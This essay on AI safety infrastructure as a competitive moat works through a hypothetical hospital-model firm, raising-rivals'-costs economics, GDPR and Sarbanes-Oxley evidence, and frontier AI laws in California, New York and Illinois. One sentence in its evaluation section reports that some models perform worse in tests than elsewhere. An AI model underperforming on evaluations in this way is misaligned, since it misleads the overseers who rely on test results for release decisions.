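# Safety Infrastructure as a Competitive Moat, and How Open Standards Have Countered It

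## What safety infrastructure is and when it blocks competition

Safety infrastructure is the set of tests, monitoring systems, compliance tools and certificates that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models use to make their models safe or to show that they are safe. A firm that owns a test everyone must pass, or that can afford compliance paperwork its rivals cannot, may also gain some protection from competition. Business writers call such protection a moat, meaning an advantage that lasts because rivals cannot copy it at a similar cost. The firm with the moat is the incumbent, already established in the market, and a firm trying to enter that market is an entrant.

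Some people still suspect AI developers of building moats of this kind. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) observed in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that big American laboratories were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models were reducing their commercial lead. Whether the suspicion is fair depends a good deal on which piece of safety infrastructure is involved.

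### One model, from training to sale

Pellow, a hypothetical company of sixty people, has just trained a language model on rented computers and wants to sell it to hospitals. The model drafts discharge letters well. It also answers questions about chemistry and pathogens, and nobody at Pellow yet knows how detailed those answers can get.

Pellow starts with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. It needs test questions and an evaluation harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and scores the answers. It also hires a red team, people who act as attackers and try to get harmful answers from the model. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on such results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the science. The review also reports that many tests don't measure the ability they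 are meant to measure, and that some models perform worse in tests than they do elsewhere. Tests without these faults are scarce and therefore valuable to whoever owns them.

Once Pellow has customers, it needs a monitoring system, the software and staff that watch a deployed model's inputs, outputs and actions for misuse or failure. Pellow also checks who its customers are and closes the accounts of those who misbehave. If Pellow had released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, it would have given up most of these controls, because copies running on other people's computers send no data back to Pellow.

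Compliance tools produce evidence of all this activity. They include activity logs, forms for reporting incidents, and the model card or system card, in which developers describe how they trained and tested the model. A regulator or the hospital's lawyers may ask for these records.

The hospital employs nobody who can judge a language model, so it asks for a certificate. The rules behind a certificate usually come from a standards body, an organisation in which firms and others agree on technical rules, such as how often a medical model may suggest a dangerous dose. An open standard is one that anyone may help write, read and implement on fair terms. Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows a product meets the standard, and an outside firm often does it for a fee. For general-purpose models, certification is the least developed part of safety infrastructure.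 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes limited standardisation and no established way to check, before release, a developer's own decision that a remaining risk is acceptable.

An interoperability rule or a commons might help Pellow. An interoperability rule is a legal duty to let other firms' products connect to one's own. If the hospital already runs a monitoring console made by Garrick, a far larger developer, the rule would require Garrick to let Pellow's model connect to it. A commons is a resource open to all users and maintained jointly or by a neutral steward. Pellow would be using one if it took its test questions from a public library that universities and companies maintain together.

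### The three-part test

A component of safety infrastructure is a moat only if all of the following hold:

1. Law or buyers require it.
2. Rivals cannot reproduce it at similar cost.
3. Its owner can withhold it.

In a hypothetical case, a company called Garrick owns a test of whether a medical model will help a user misuse dangerous drugs. Every large hospital group refuses to buy a model that has not passed it. Garrick wrote the questions from five years of its own customers' attempts at misuse. Its competitor Pellow, which has no customers yet, would have to spend several times as much to assemble anything comparable. Garrick also decides who may run the test. This gives Garrick a moat, because Pellow cannot sell to these hospitals without Garrick's permission to run the test, however safe its model is.

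Garrick could not shut Pellow out of the market if any one of three facts were different. First, if the hospitals stopped requiring the test, Garrick might still win customers by having a good one, but that would be ordinary competition on quality, and Pellow would be free to sell. Second, if the hospitals accepted an equivalent test, and a university team could write one for what Garrick spent, Garrick's refusal would delay Pellow but do little else. Third, if the requirement and the cost of writing a test stayed the same, but a neutral body held the questions and had to run them for any applicant at a posted fee, Garrick could no longer stop Pellow from taking the test. Pellow would still have to pass it before selling to the hospitals, as it should with a safety test.

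Real cases will be messier because each condition comes in degrees. A requirement can be a statute or only a habit among purchasing departments. Time counts as well as money, since a certificate that takes eighteen months to obtain can ruin a young company that could easily afford the fee. An owner can also withhold access without refusing it outright, by raising the price, changing the terms of use or bundling it with another product. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) lists these three moves among the ways a company that controls a leading AI model could squeeze the smaller firms that build on it.

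### Barriers that nobody controls

Public debate about moats tends to group together barriers that work quite differently. Some affect every firm equally. If a law takes one per cent of each developer's revenue to fund an office that investigates AI accidents, Garrick and Pellow lose the same fraction, and neither gains an advantage over the other.

A flat charge, by contrast, is a heavier burden for a smaller company. A $2 million annual audit costs Pellow 10% of its $20 million revenue, but it costs Garrick only 0.02% if Garrick's revenue is $10 billion. The audit therefore gives Garrick an advantage over Pellow, even if nobody at Garrick asked for it.

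Incumbents also control some barriers directly, and can raise them, lower them or aim them at a particular rival. Corrigan gives an example from web search. Microsoft announced that it would build OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine, and shortly afterwards raised the price of outside access to Bing. Soon after the increase, DuckDuckGo, a competitor that uses that access, released its own AI search product.

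Only a barrier that an incumbent controls can pass the three-part test. The flat-cost audit fails because no competitor owns it or can withhold it. This definition of "moat" is narrower than the one in most newspaper columns, and an audit that fails the test could still put Pellow out of business. The distinction is useful because the two kinds of barrier need different remedies. An exemption for small firms deals with a flat cost but doesn't stop an owner from refusing access. A duty to grant access addresses that refusal, though the audit remains as expensive as before.

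### Why AI was concentrated already

AI is a hard business to enter for reasons other than safety rules. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, traced the difficulty to the cost of training. A developer pays an enormous sum before it sells anything, then very little for each answer the model gives, so the average cost of an answer falls as sales grow. An entrant has to reach a large scale quickly or charge more than its rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the cost of developing leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027.

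Most of the money goes on inputs that few firms can supply, most clearly computing power. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 policy brief, reports that three companies held 74 per cent of the world cloud market in 2023, and that the chip designer Nvidia held 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, on which developers train most models. Companies that already run search engines, email services or social networks have an advantage in data. Vipra and Korinek pointed out that an entrant must hire some of its staff from the market leaders because talent is scarce.

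OpenAI's history shows how much these inputs can constrain a company even when safety requirements play no part. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI could not pay for the computing power its users consumed. According to Corrigan, it took $10 billion in cash and cloud credits from Microsoft in January 2023, and in return made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and promised it 75 per cent of profits until Microsoft had recouped the investment.

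Estimates of concentration in the market for the models themselves depend on the measure used. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

| Layer | Index |
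|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Machines that print leading-edge chips | 10,000 |

On these figures, the least concentrated layer is models, where nearly all the argument about safety rules takes place. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also finds computing hardware more concentrated than models, though its index counts business relationships, and weighting by revenue would probably raise the scores. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, and over the same period quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent. Companies that offered the best quality for a given price held that position for only a few months at a time. The OECD nonetheless calls this market highly oligopolistic and expects the risks to competition to grow.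 The number of firms selling language models is a poor guide to how many can afford to train the next leading one, and Vipra and Korinek had expected this split, with few firms at the front and many behind them.

From a rough estimate based on staffing, Olson (2026) concluded in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that investment in safety roles resembled "a rounding error" next to the money that goes into making AI systems more powerful. Safety spending can hardly be the main reason so few firms train leading models. However, even an inexpensive safety requirement can block entry if one competitor controls who may meet it.

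### Shield or handicap

Basic economics supports the view that required safety work shields incumbents. Vipra and Korinek argued that compliance costs are largely fixed, so large firms bear them more easily and a heavier burden can entrench a monopoly. They also warned that developers might lobby for safety standards because the standards would keep competitors out.

Critics have made this argument most forcefully against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted fresh accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* raised the prospect of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated firms instead of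 the public. Provos (2026), in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, objected that Anthropic's proposals would create a "permissioned market", binding law-abiding American companies while open-weight models spread beyond the law's reach. But if hospitals and banks can lawfully use the open-weight models instead, restricting American companies protects nobody from that competition, which weakens the claim that the proposals would create a permissioned market.

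According to an analysis on Lawfare, Amodei replies that regulation should reduce the hurdles for smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. Coverage thresholds can do this by applying a law only to companies above a certain level of computing power, revenue or spending, and they would exempt Pellow. They help a firm that is about to catch up with the leaders less, because it loses the exemption at roughly the point where it begins to worry an incumbent.

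The opposing view is that safety work is a handicap. A developer that holds a model back for more tests may lose customers to one that does not, a danger that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 experts. One expected market pressure to push firms into releasing models even when they knew internally that outsized harm was probable. But another thought developers would want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident for fear of the backlash, which is a commercial reason for care.

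*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a version of the handicap mathematically, with one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The supplier may spend too little on safety because it is not fully paid for the benefit its spending creates. But competition among the firms building the products generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, so even in theory competition does not always reduce safety.

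Much of the disagreement depends on whether the safety work is compulsory. While it is voluntary, a careful developer has expenses that a careless one avoids. Once a law requires it of everyone, the careless developer has to build tests and monitoring from nothing, while the careful one already has them and pays little extra. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for gaining by making competitors' costs rise more than one's own. A developer that loses business through its caution therefore has a commercial reason to want the law, even if its fears are entirely sincere. Lobbying for safety rules is thus poor evidence of motive either way, but an outsider can check whether Pellow can get the test it needs and who sets the price.

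## Why fixed compliance costs favour large firms

A fixed compliance cost favours large firms because they can spread it over more sales. If a firm pays a fixed cost F each year and sells q units, compliance adds F/q to the average cost of a unit. A firm that sells a hundred times as many units has a hundredth of the compliance cost per unit, even if its product is no better or safer.

Suppose Pellow has grown to $200 million a year in revenue, against Garrick's $20 billion, and a new law costs each of them $20 million a year. (These figures are invented.) That cost is 10% of Pellow's revenue and 0.1% of Garrick's. If both charge $1 for a discharge letter, the law adds ten cents to the average cost of Pellow's letters and a tenth of a cent to Garrick's.

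Some compliance costs are not fixed. Reviewing a model's suspicious conversations takes more staff as traffic grows, so this cost acts like a tax on revenue and gives Garrick no advantage.

### Whether to enter

Pellow can't expect to keep its hospitals if it adds ten cents to its price, because Garrick doesn't have to do the same. The law also doesn't change the cost of writing one more letter, which is the cost a firm normally considers when it sets a price. But F does affect which firms are in the business. A firm enters or stays only if it expects its profit before compliance to be greater than F. With a profit margin of 15% before compliance, Pellow earns $30 million, pays the $20 million and stays open. With a margin of 8%, it earns $16 million and closes. At the same 8%, Garrick earns $1.6 billion, and compliance takes 1.25% of that.

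An entrant has to estimate its profit in advance. Suppose a start-up has a one-in-five chance of making a product that earns $80 million a year, and will otherwise earn nothing. Its expected profit is $16 million a year, which is less than the cost of compliance, so it stays out, and hospitals lose a one-in-five chance of a very good product. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines the role of this uncertainty in the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In the paper's model, if developers can foresee which apps will succeed, higher costs remove only apps that few people would have used. But if they can't predict success at all, a rule that halves entry also halves the number of future successes.

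### What the incumbent gains

So far Garrick only suffers less than Pellow, but it may also come out ahead. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows when this happens. It models a dominant firm that sets the price and a fringe of small rivals that accept it. Each rival produces until the cost of one more unit equals the price. When a rule raises everyone's costs, the small firms produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its average cost does.

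How far the price rises depends on how easily customers can do without the product. For a small change, the model gives

price rise = rise in the fringe's cost of one more unit × s / (s + e)

where e is the percentage by which demand falls when the price goes up by 1%, and s is the fringe's market share multiplied by the percentage by which it expands output when the price goes up by 1%. Take an invented market in which the fringe has half the sales and expands by 2%, so that s is 1, and a rule that adds $10 to the fringe's cost per unit.

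| Demand response (e) | Price rise | Rise in dominant firm's average cost | Dominant firm's gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $8 | $3 | $5 |
| 4 | $2 | $3 | −$1 |
| 0.25 | $8 | $9 | −$1 |

The first row might describe hospitals that have come to depend on the software. In the second row, doctors can easily go back to typing the letters themselves, so the price barely changes and the rule leaves the dominant firm worse off. In the third row, the rule costs the dominant firm nearly as much as it costs its rivals.

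Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more believable strategy than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Raising rivals' costs brings in money at once, whether or not any rival leaves the market. One of their examples was a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

A flat annual audit fits the model badly, however, because it doesn't change the cost of producing one more unit. The price rises only if the audit drives a firm out of the market. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that a remaining firm can then profit even if its own fixed costs rise as much as everyone else's, or more.

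Suppose that, before fixed costs, a firm earns $36 million a year if it is alone, $16 million if it has one rival and $9 million if it has two. These numbers are invented, but their proportions follow a textbook model of competition. Fixed costs are $8 million per firm, so three firms each make a profit of $1 million. One of them then persuades the government to adopt a rule that costs every firm another $1 million. This reduces each firm's profit to zero, and one firm quits. The remaining two each earn $16 million, pay $9 million in fixed costs and keep $7 million.

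The scheme can easily go wrong. A rule costing $500,000 would have removed nobody and halved the lobbying firm's profit. A rule costing $7.5 million would have left the two survivors with $500,000 each, less than they had before. The firm behind the rule also has to be sure that it won't be the one to quit. Hviid and Olczak argue that rivals will take the lobbying as a sign that the firm means to stay. They also show that the survivor can be less efficient than the firm it drives out.

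### Websites after the GDPR

The GDPR, enforceable since 25 May 2018, restricts how firms process personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked which outside vendors 27,303 popular websites used before and after that date. Websites hire these vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors and host videos, and a visitor's browser contacts them as the page loads. The researchers opened each site's home page with a browser that appeared to be in France, once just before the deadline and 13 more times up to December, and recorded which vendors the browser contacted.

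Within a week, the average site had gone from 14.5 vendors to 12.4, and sites mostly kept the big ones. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index rose by 17% for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and by 25% for advertising vendors. Excluding Google and Facebook, the index for all vendors fell slightly.

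By the end of the year the overall index had fallen back to about 146, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before the law. R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* presents the 17% rise as a clear example of regulation helping large firms, but does not mention the later fall.

That recovery is hard to interpret. Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group, since the law also changed how sites outside Europe treated European visitors. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the deadline, and continued growth could have hidden a lasting effect of the law. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so some sites may have brought vendors back because nobody was punishing them. The concentration might have lasted under stricter enforcement.

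F/q isn't the obvious cause of the initial rise either. Websites chose the vendors, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that they may have favoured large ones for a better product or for better compliance, which would limit the websites' own legal risk. A hospital's lawyers could prefer Garrick to Pellow for the same reasons, even if Pellow had paid for every test.

Privacy-compliance vendors benefited from the law. By December, sites' use of them had more than doubled, and the concentration index for this group had risen from 3,825 to 5,985. Few sites used these vendors, so a modest number of choices could change the index a lot. Still, the rise suggests that a law can concentrate the market for compliance tools as well as the market it regulates.

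### The missing apps

The effects on apps look much larger, and researchers disagree more about the cause. Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Around 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Entry of new apps fell by 47%.

The apps that left had accounted for only about 3% of use, so their departure can't have changed concentration much. Users probably lost more from the apps that never arrived. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as entry overall, which is roughly what the model predicts when developers have little idea which apps will succeed.

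In a 2022 response, Kollnig and Binns of the University of Oxford argued that Google had removed most of the vanished apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and it then removed those that developers had stopped updating, the first such purge in the store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps continually, saw no comparable drop.

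Google's purge is a good explanation for the exits, but it explains less of the fall in entry. By Janßen and colleagues' figures, the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store, which Google doesn't control. Of 650 developers in Germany who answered a survey, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided against launching an app they had developed.

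Comparing app exits by developers' location doesn't show whether the law caused them. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, as did between 38% and 50% of apps by developers in six other countries, including Japan and India. Janßen and colleagues see this as a sign of how far the law reached, but one would also expect similar rates if the law had little to do with the exits.

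App entry was still low in 2020, averaging about 60,000 new apps a quarter, compared with roughly 200,000 before the GDPR. Even if the GDPR caused the whole decline, fixed compliance costs would explain only part of it, because the law also made it harder to earn money from targeted advertising.

### Why mid-sized firms pay most

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) found that the share of a firm's wage bill spent on compliance first rises with firm size and then falls. If compliance costs were entirely fixed, the share would fall steadily as firms grew. The researchers scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then applied the scores to government data on staff and wages at about 1.2 million American workplaces between 2002 and 2014. On their strictest definition, compliance takes an average of 1.34% of a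 firm's wage bill.

The share rises until a firm has around 500 employees and then declines. At the peak it is 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. It seems to rise mainly because many rules exempt small firms and start to apply as they grow. Beyond the peak, fixed costs have the greater effect, as large firms give the work to specialists who do it more efficiently. Trebbi and colleagues tested whether inspectors are more lenient with small firms and found no evidence that this mattered. Having to follow the rules of several states doesn't explain the pattern either, because it also appears among firms with only one workplace.

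A company of sixty people, like Pellow when it started, spends proportionally more on compliance as it grows towards the peak, while Garrick is already past it. The disadvantage is modest, though. If a firm at the peak spends 2% of its wage bill on compliance, one of the largest firms spends about 1.7%.

The study covers only existing firms and doesn't separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and building a compliance system, which entrants must still pay but incumbents already have. The light burden on the smallest firms is therefore poor evidence that entry is cheap. The study also can't show whether regulation made any industry more concentrated, because it compares firms of different sizes and doesn't follow a market before and after a rule.

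### Audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the act requires publicly traded companies to assess their internal financial controls, and requires many of them to have an outside auditor confirm the assessment. In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office compared audit fees across companies. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces the results. The smallest companies, with a market value of $75 million or less, paid a median of $1.14 for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for those worth over $1 billion.

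That is a ratio of almost nine to one, about what one would expect from F/q, but Sarbanes-Oxley can't explain all of it. The ratio was already just over nine to one before fees climbed, with 64 cents for the smallest companies and 7 cents for the largest in the first column of the same table. Fees rose for everybody, and the proportions hardly changed. Most of the smallest companies also did not yet have to comply with Section 404, because regulators had postponed their deadline to July 2007, as Fox News reported. Something else must have pushed up their fees, perhaps other parts of the act or a general increase in what auditors charged.

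Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, isolated the effect of Section 404 by comparing companies that had to comply with those that qualified for the postponement because they had less than $75 million of shares in public hands. Complying made companies report their earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended, but it also imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small firms. The comparison is imperfect because companies can partly choose which side of the limit they fall on. *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) explains that insiders can buy up shares to keep the total below it.

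GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) again found that smaller companies bore the heavier burden, even though larger ones paid more in dollars, and that exemptions gave the smaller companies some relief. Size may not be the only reason for the difference. Radical Compliance's *A Question on SOX Compliance Costs* notes that small companies tend to have weaker financial processes, so their auditors have to do more testing. A small company could reduce that part of the cost by improving these processes.

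None of these studies measured concentration in the markets where the companies sell their products. RAND's researchers said the costs had led more small companies to leave the stock market, according to Fox News, but a company that goes private can keep selling to the same customers.

### Compliance beside a billion-dollar training run

Developers of leading AI models have to pay for training before they can enter the market, a cost that app makers don't face. If training costs T and compliance costs F, a company enters only if it expects to earn more than T + F. With T at $1 billion and F at the hypothetical $20 million, compliance adds 2% to the cost of entry. The law would change the decision only for a company that expected to earn between $1 billion and $1.02 billion, and nobody can forecast the earnings of an untrained model that precisely. The steep fall in new apps after the GDPR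 is therefore a poor guide to how a similar law would affect developers of leading models.

The fixed-cost argument applies better to companies that adapt somebody else's model. A firm that spends $2 million adjusting an open-weight model for hospitals would face a compliance bill ten times its development cost. A law that covered such firms could keep many of them out of the market, including some that would have succeeded. An exemption for small firms would protect them only until they grew.

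The R Street Institute argues that strong competition, including from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives AI incumbents a reason to want costly rules. They may well have that motive, but a flat charge is an ineffective way to drive out a large rival. If the rival has $500 million a year left after paying for training, the rule would have to cost it about $500 million a year, and the incumbent would normally have to pay the same amount. A rule that delayed the rival's releases by several months might do more damage for far less money.

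The shift among website vendors is easier to imagine in AI, because a customer's fear of liability doesn't depend on what its supplier spent on training. Hospitals could drop Pellow the week a law took effect. The GDPR evidence doesn't show whether they would come back under a regulator that actually issued fines. It also comes from a market with hundreds of vendors, where losing a few made little difference. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so losing one would matter much more, but we can't predict whether a particular company will survive from an average over thousands of websites or millions of apps.

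## Which AI developers the safety laws cover, and at what cost

A $20 million compliance cost can close a company like Pellow only if the law covers that company. American legislators have mostly tried to leave such companies out. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) call for laws that track the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier."

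### The state laws

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has far more obligations. Revenue from affiliates, such as a parent company that controls the developer, counts toward the $500 million.

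Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, listing the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of serious danger. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and report to the state, normally every three months, on the risks of using their models internally. The law's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to these large developers.

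New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require as identical, so complying in a second state should cost much less than complying in the first. However, New York has a shorter deadline for incident reports, at 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large frontier developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file before it may operate a frontier model in the state, and must pay a "pro rata" share of the regulator's costs. The clause doesn't specify whether these shares depend on revenue or are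 equal for every developer, and equal shares would be a greater burden for the smallest company covered.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. Most of its duties fall on frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice.

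### Europe and Anthropic's proposal

The EU's AI Act covers smaller models as well. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^23 operations must supply technical documentation and a copyright policy. Above 10^25, they must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The European AI Office can place a smaller model in this upper tier. The thresholds don't depend on revenue, so a small company that trains a large model is in the same tier as Google. The code of practice that accompanies the act offers some relief, since it lets a developer go without an outside evaluator if it can't find a suitable one. The EU amended the act in July 2026, and The National Law Review reported that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems,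 which are a separate part of the act.

Anthropic wants American rules that go beyond disclosure. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator and maintain a security programme that could withstand both outsiders and disloyal staff. The proposal includes options for a government agency to stop a developer from releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation. Fines would rise with worldwide revenue.

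| Rules | Threshold for the main duties | Distinctive requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Public safety framework | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Share of regulator's costs | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier model and $500 million revenue | Yearly outside audit | Starts 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
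| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation | Model evaluation and cybersecurity | In force |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 operations, and $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending | Power to block releases | Proposal only |

### Which companies fall inside

Public estimates suggest that very few companies have trained a model above the Californian threshold. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three such models: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more models were between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. On that count, California's main duties covered two companies, while about eighteen models met the computing tests in the EU rules and in Anthropic's proposal.

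The count is probably too low. Epoch has to estimate computing power from outside the companies, newer models are likely to have used more of it, and SB 53 also covers companies that have only begun a large enough training run. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI as companies the Illinois law will cover, but none of Epoch's three models is Anthropic's.

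Pellow, with $200 million in revenue, is not subject to the main duties in any of the three states. A company that adapts someone else's open-weight model for hospitals is most likely not subject to them either, because California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself has used, and a $2 million adaptation uses very little. A flat compliance bill would be most damaging to this kind of business. The EU puts some duties on companies that adapt models, but CSIS describes them as light transparency obligations.

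### What compliance costs

In 2023, training a model with 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. A company with that much to spend on training can also afford some lawyers. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold of 10^26 operations will cover companies with less money. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, addressed this by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. The revenue threshold in SB 53 has a similar effect.

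The compliance cost estimates in the Institute's paper come mostly from other fields. California's government put the initial cost of the state's consumer privacy law at about $55 billion, and another estimate puts the cost of complying with financial-crime rules in the United States and Canada at $61 billion. Both totals cover a vast number of businesses, so they do little to help estimate the cost for one AI developer.

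An early version of a Californian bill on chatbots for children would have created a state standards board costing between $7.5 million and $15 million a year. If New York's new office cost $15 million a year and five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $3 million, or 0.6% of revenue for a company just over the threshold.

A developer's own compliance costs depend mainly on staff. If the state laws required 40 full-time employees at $500,000 each (both numbers are invented), compliance would cost $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. The threshold therefore limits how large a fixed cost can be relative to revenue.

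Incumbents' additional costs would be lower than this because they already do much of the work. California's legislators noted that the major developers had begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A company that reaches the threshold for the first time can study those documents, since SB 53 makes them public. In the EU, by contrast, similar disclosures go directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The newcomer still has to run its own tests and hire its own staff.

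California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, a twentieth of the assumed $20 million. Fines can add up over several violations, but a company that cared little about its reputation might still find it cheaper to break the law. Illinois allows fines of up to $3 million per violation, the Daily Herald reported, and New York allows the same for repeated violations. Weak penalties make the laws less effective both at protecting the public and as a barrier to entry.

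SB 53 may also help entrants. It calls for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power, if the state budget funds it. Most entrants would gain far more from cheap computing than from an exemption from paperwork.

### Whether the thresholds catch challengers

Provos accepts that Anthropic's thresholds spare small laboratories, but objects that a well-funded challenger would come under the rules just as it became a credible threat. The $1 billion spending test could cover a laboratory with no revenue. Anthropic already pays for evaluators, lawyers and system cards, so a law requiring them of everyone would turn its existing overhead into a moat. Customers would lose if that delayed cheaper products. In July 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai was charging $4.40 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of output from its open-weight model GLM 5.2,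 while Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Fable 5.

Defenders of thresholds reply that only large firms then bear the cost. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* describes careful proposals as trying to regulate only the companies that do the riskiest work and can best afford to comply. Compliance costs alone do look like a weak barrier, since a challenger spending $1 billion a year on research is unlikely to give up over another $20 million.

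Delay could hurt it more. One option in Anthropic's proposal would let an agency block a developer's next model if the independent evaluator had too little time or access for a proper evaluation. An incumbent that has worked with the same evaluator for years runs less risk of this than a company hiring its first, especially while qualified evaluators are scarce. Anthropic would give developers six months after the law's enactment to hire an evaluator, but proposes no such period for a company that crosses the threshold later. Adding one would answer part of Provos's objection.

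Provos's argument fits the existing state laws less well because their financial threshold is based on revenue rather than spending. A start-up that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in California's lighter tier, with no fines under the act, even while it trained a model as capable as any incumbent's. It would lose this relief if a large company controlled it, because the parent's revenue would then count. Because the threshold uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a company whose sales pass $500 million in March has until January to prepare.

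The thresholds could also fall over time. Provos says that Anthropic proposes to replace the computing test with a capability test as training gets cheaper, so that the rules would expand "by design". Anthropic says more tentatively that such a threshold "may make sense" over time. Unless Anthropic also dropped its financial test, the rules would still not cover a capable model from a small company. Provos concedes that the current test may not cover the developers of GLM and Kimi, another Chinese model.

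So far, legislators have tended to narrow their bills. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models, small models that learn from the outputs of larger ones, if they cost at least $5 million in computing power. CSIS thinks this clause was a response to DeepSeek's cheap R1 model. The final act doesn't include it. SB 1047 would have covered some fine-tuned models that cost $10 million, but SB 53 dropped that provision. A Michigan bill would still cover developers of $5 million models if they have spent enough on computing over the previous year, but in June it was not close to approval.

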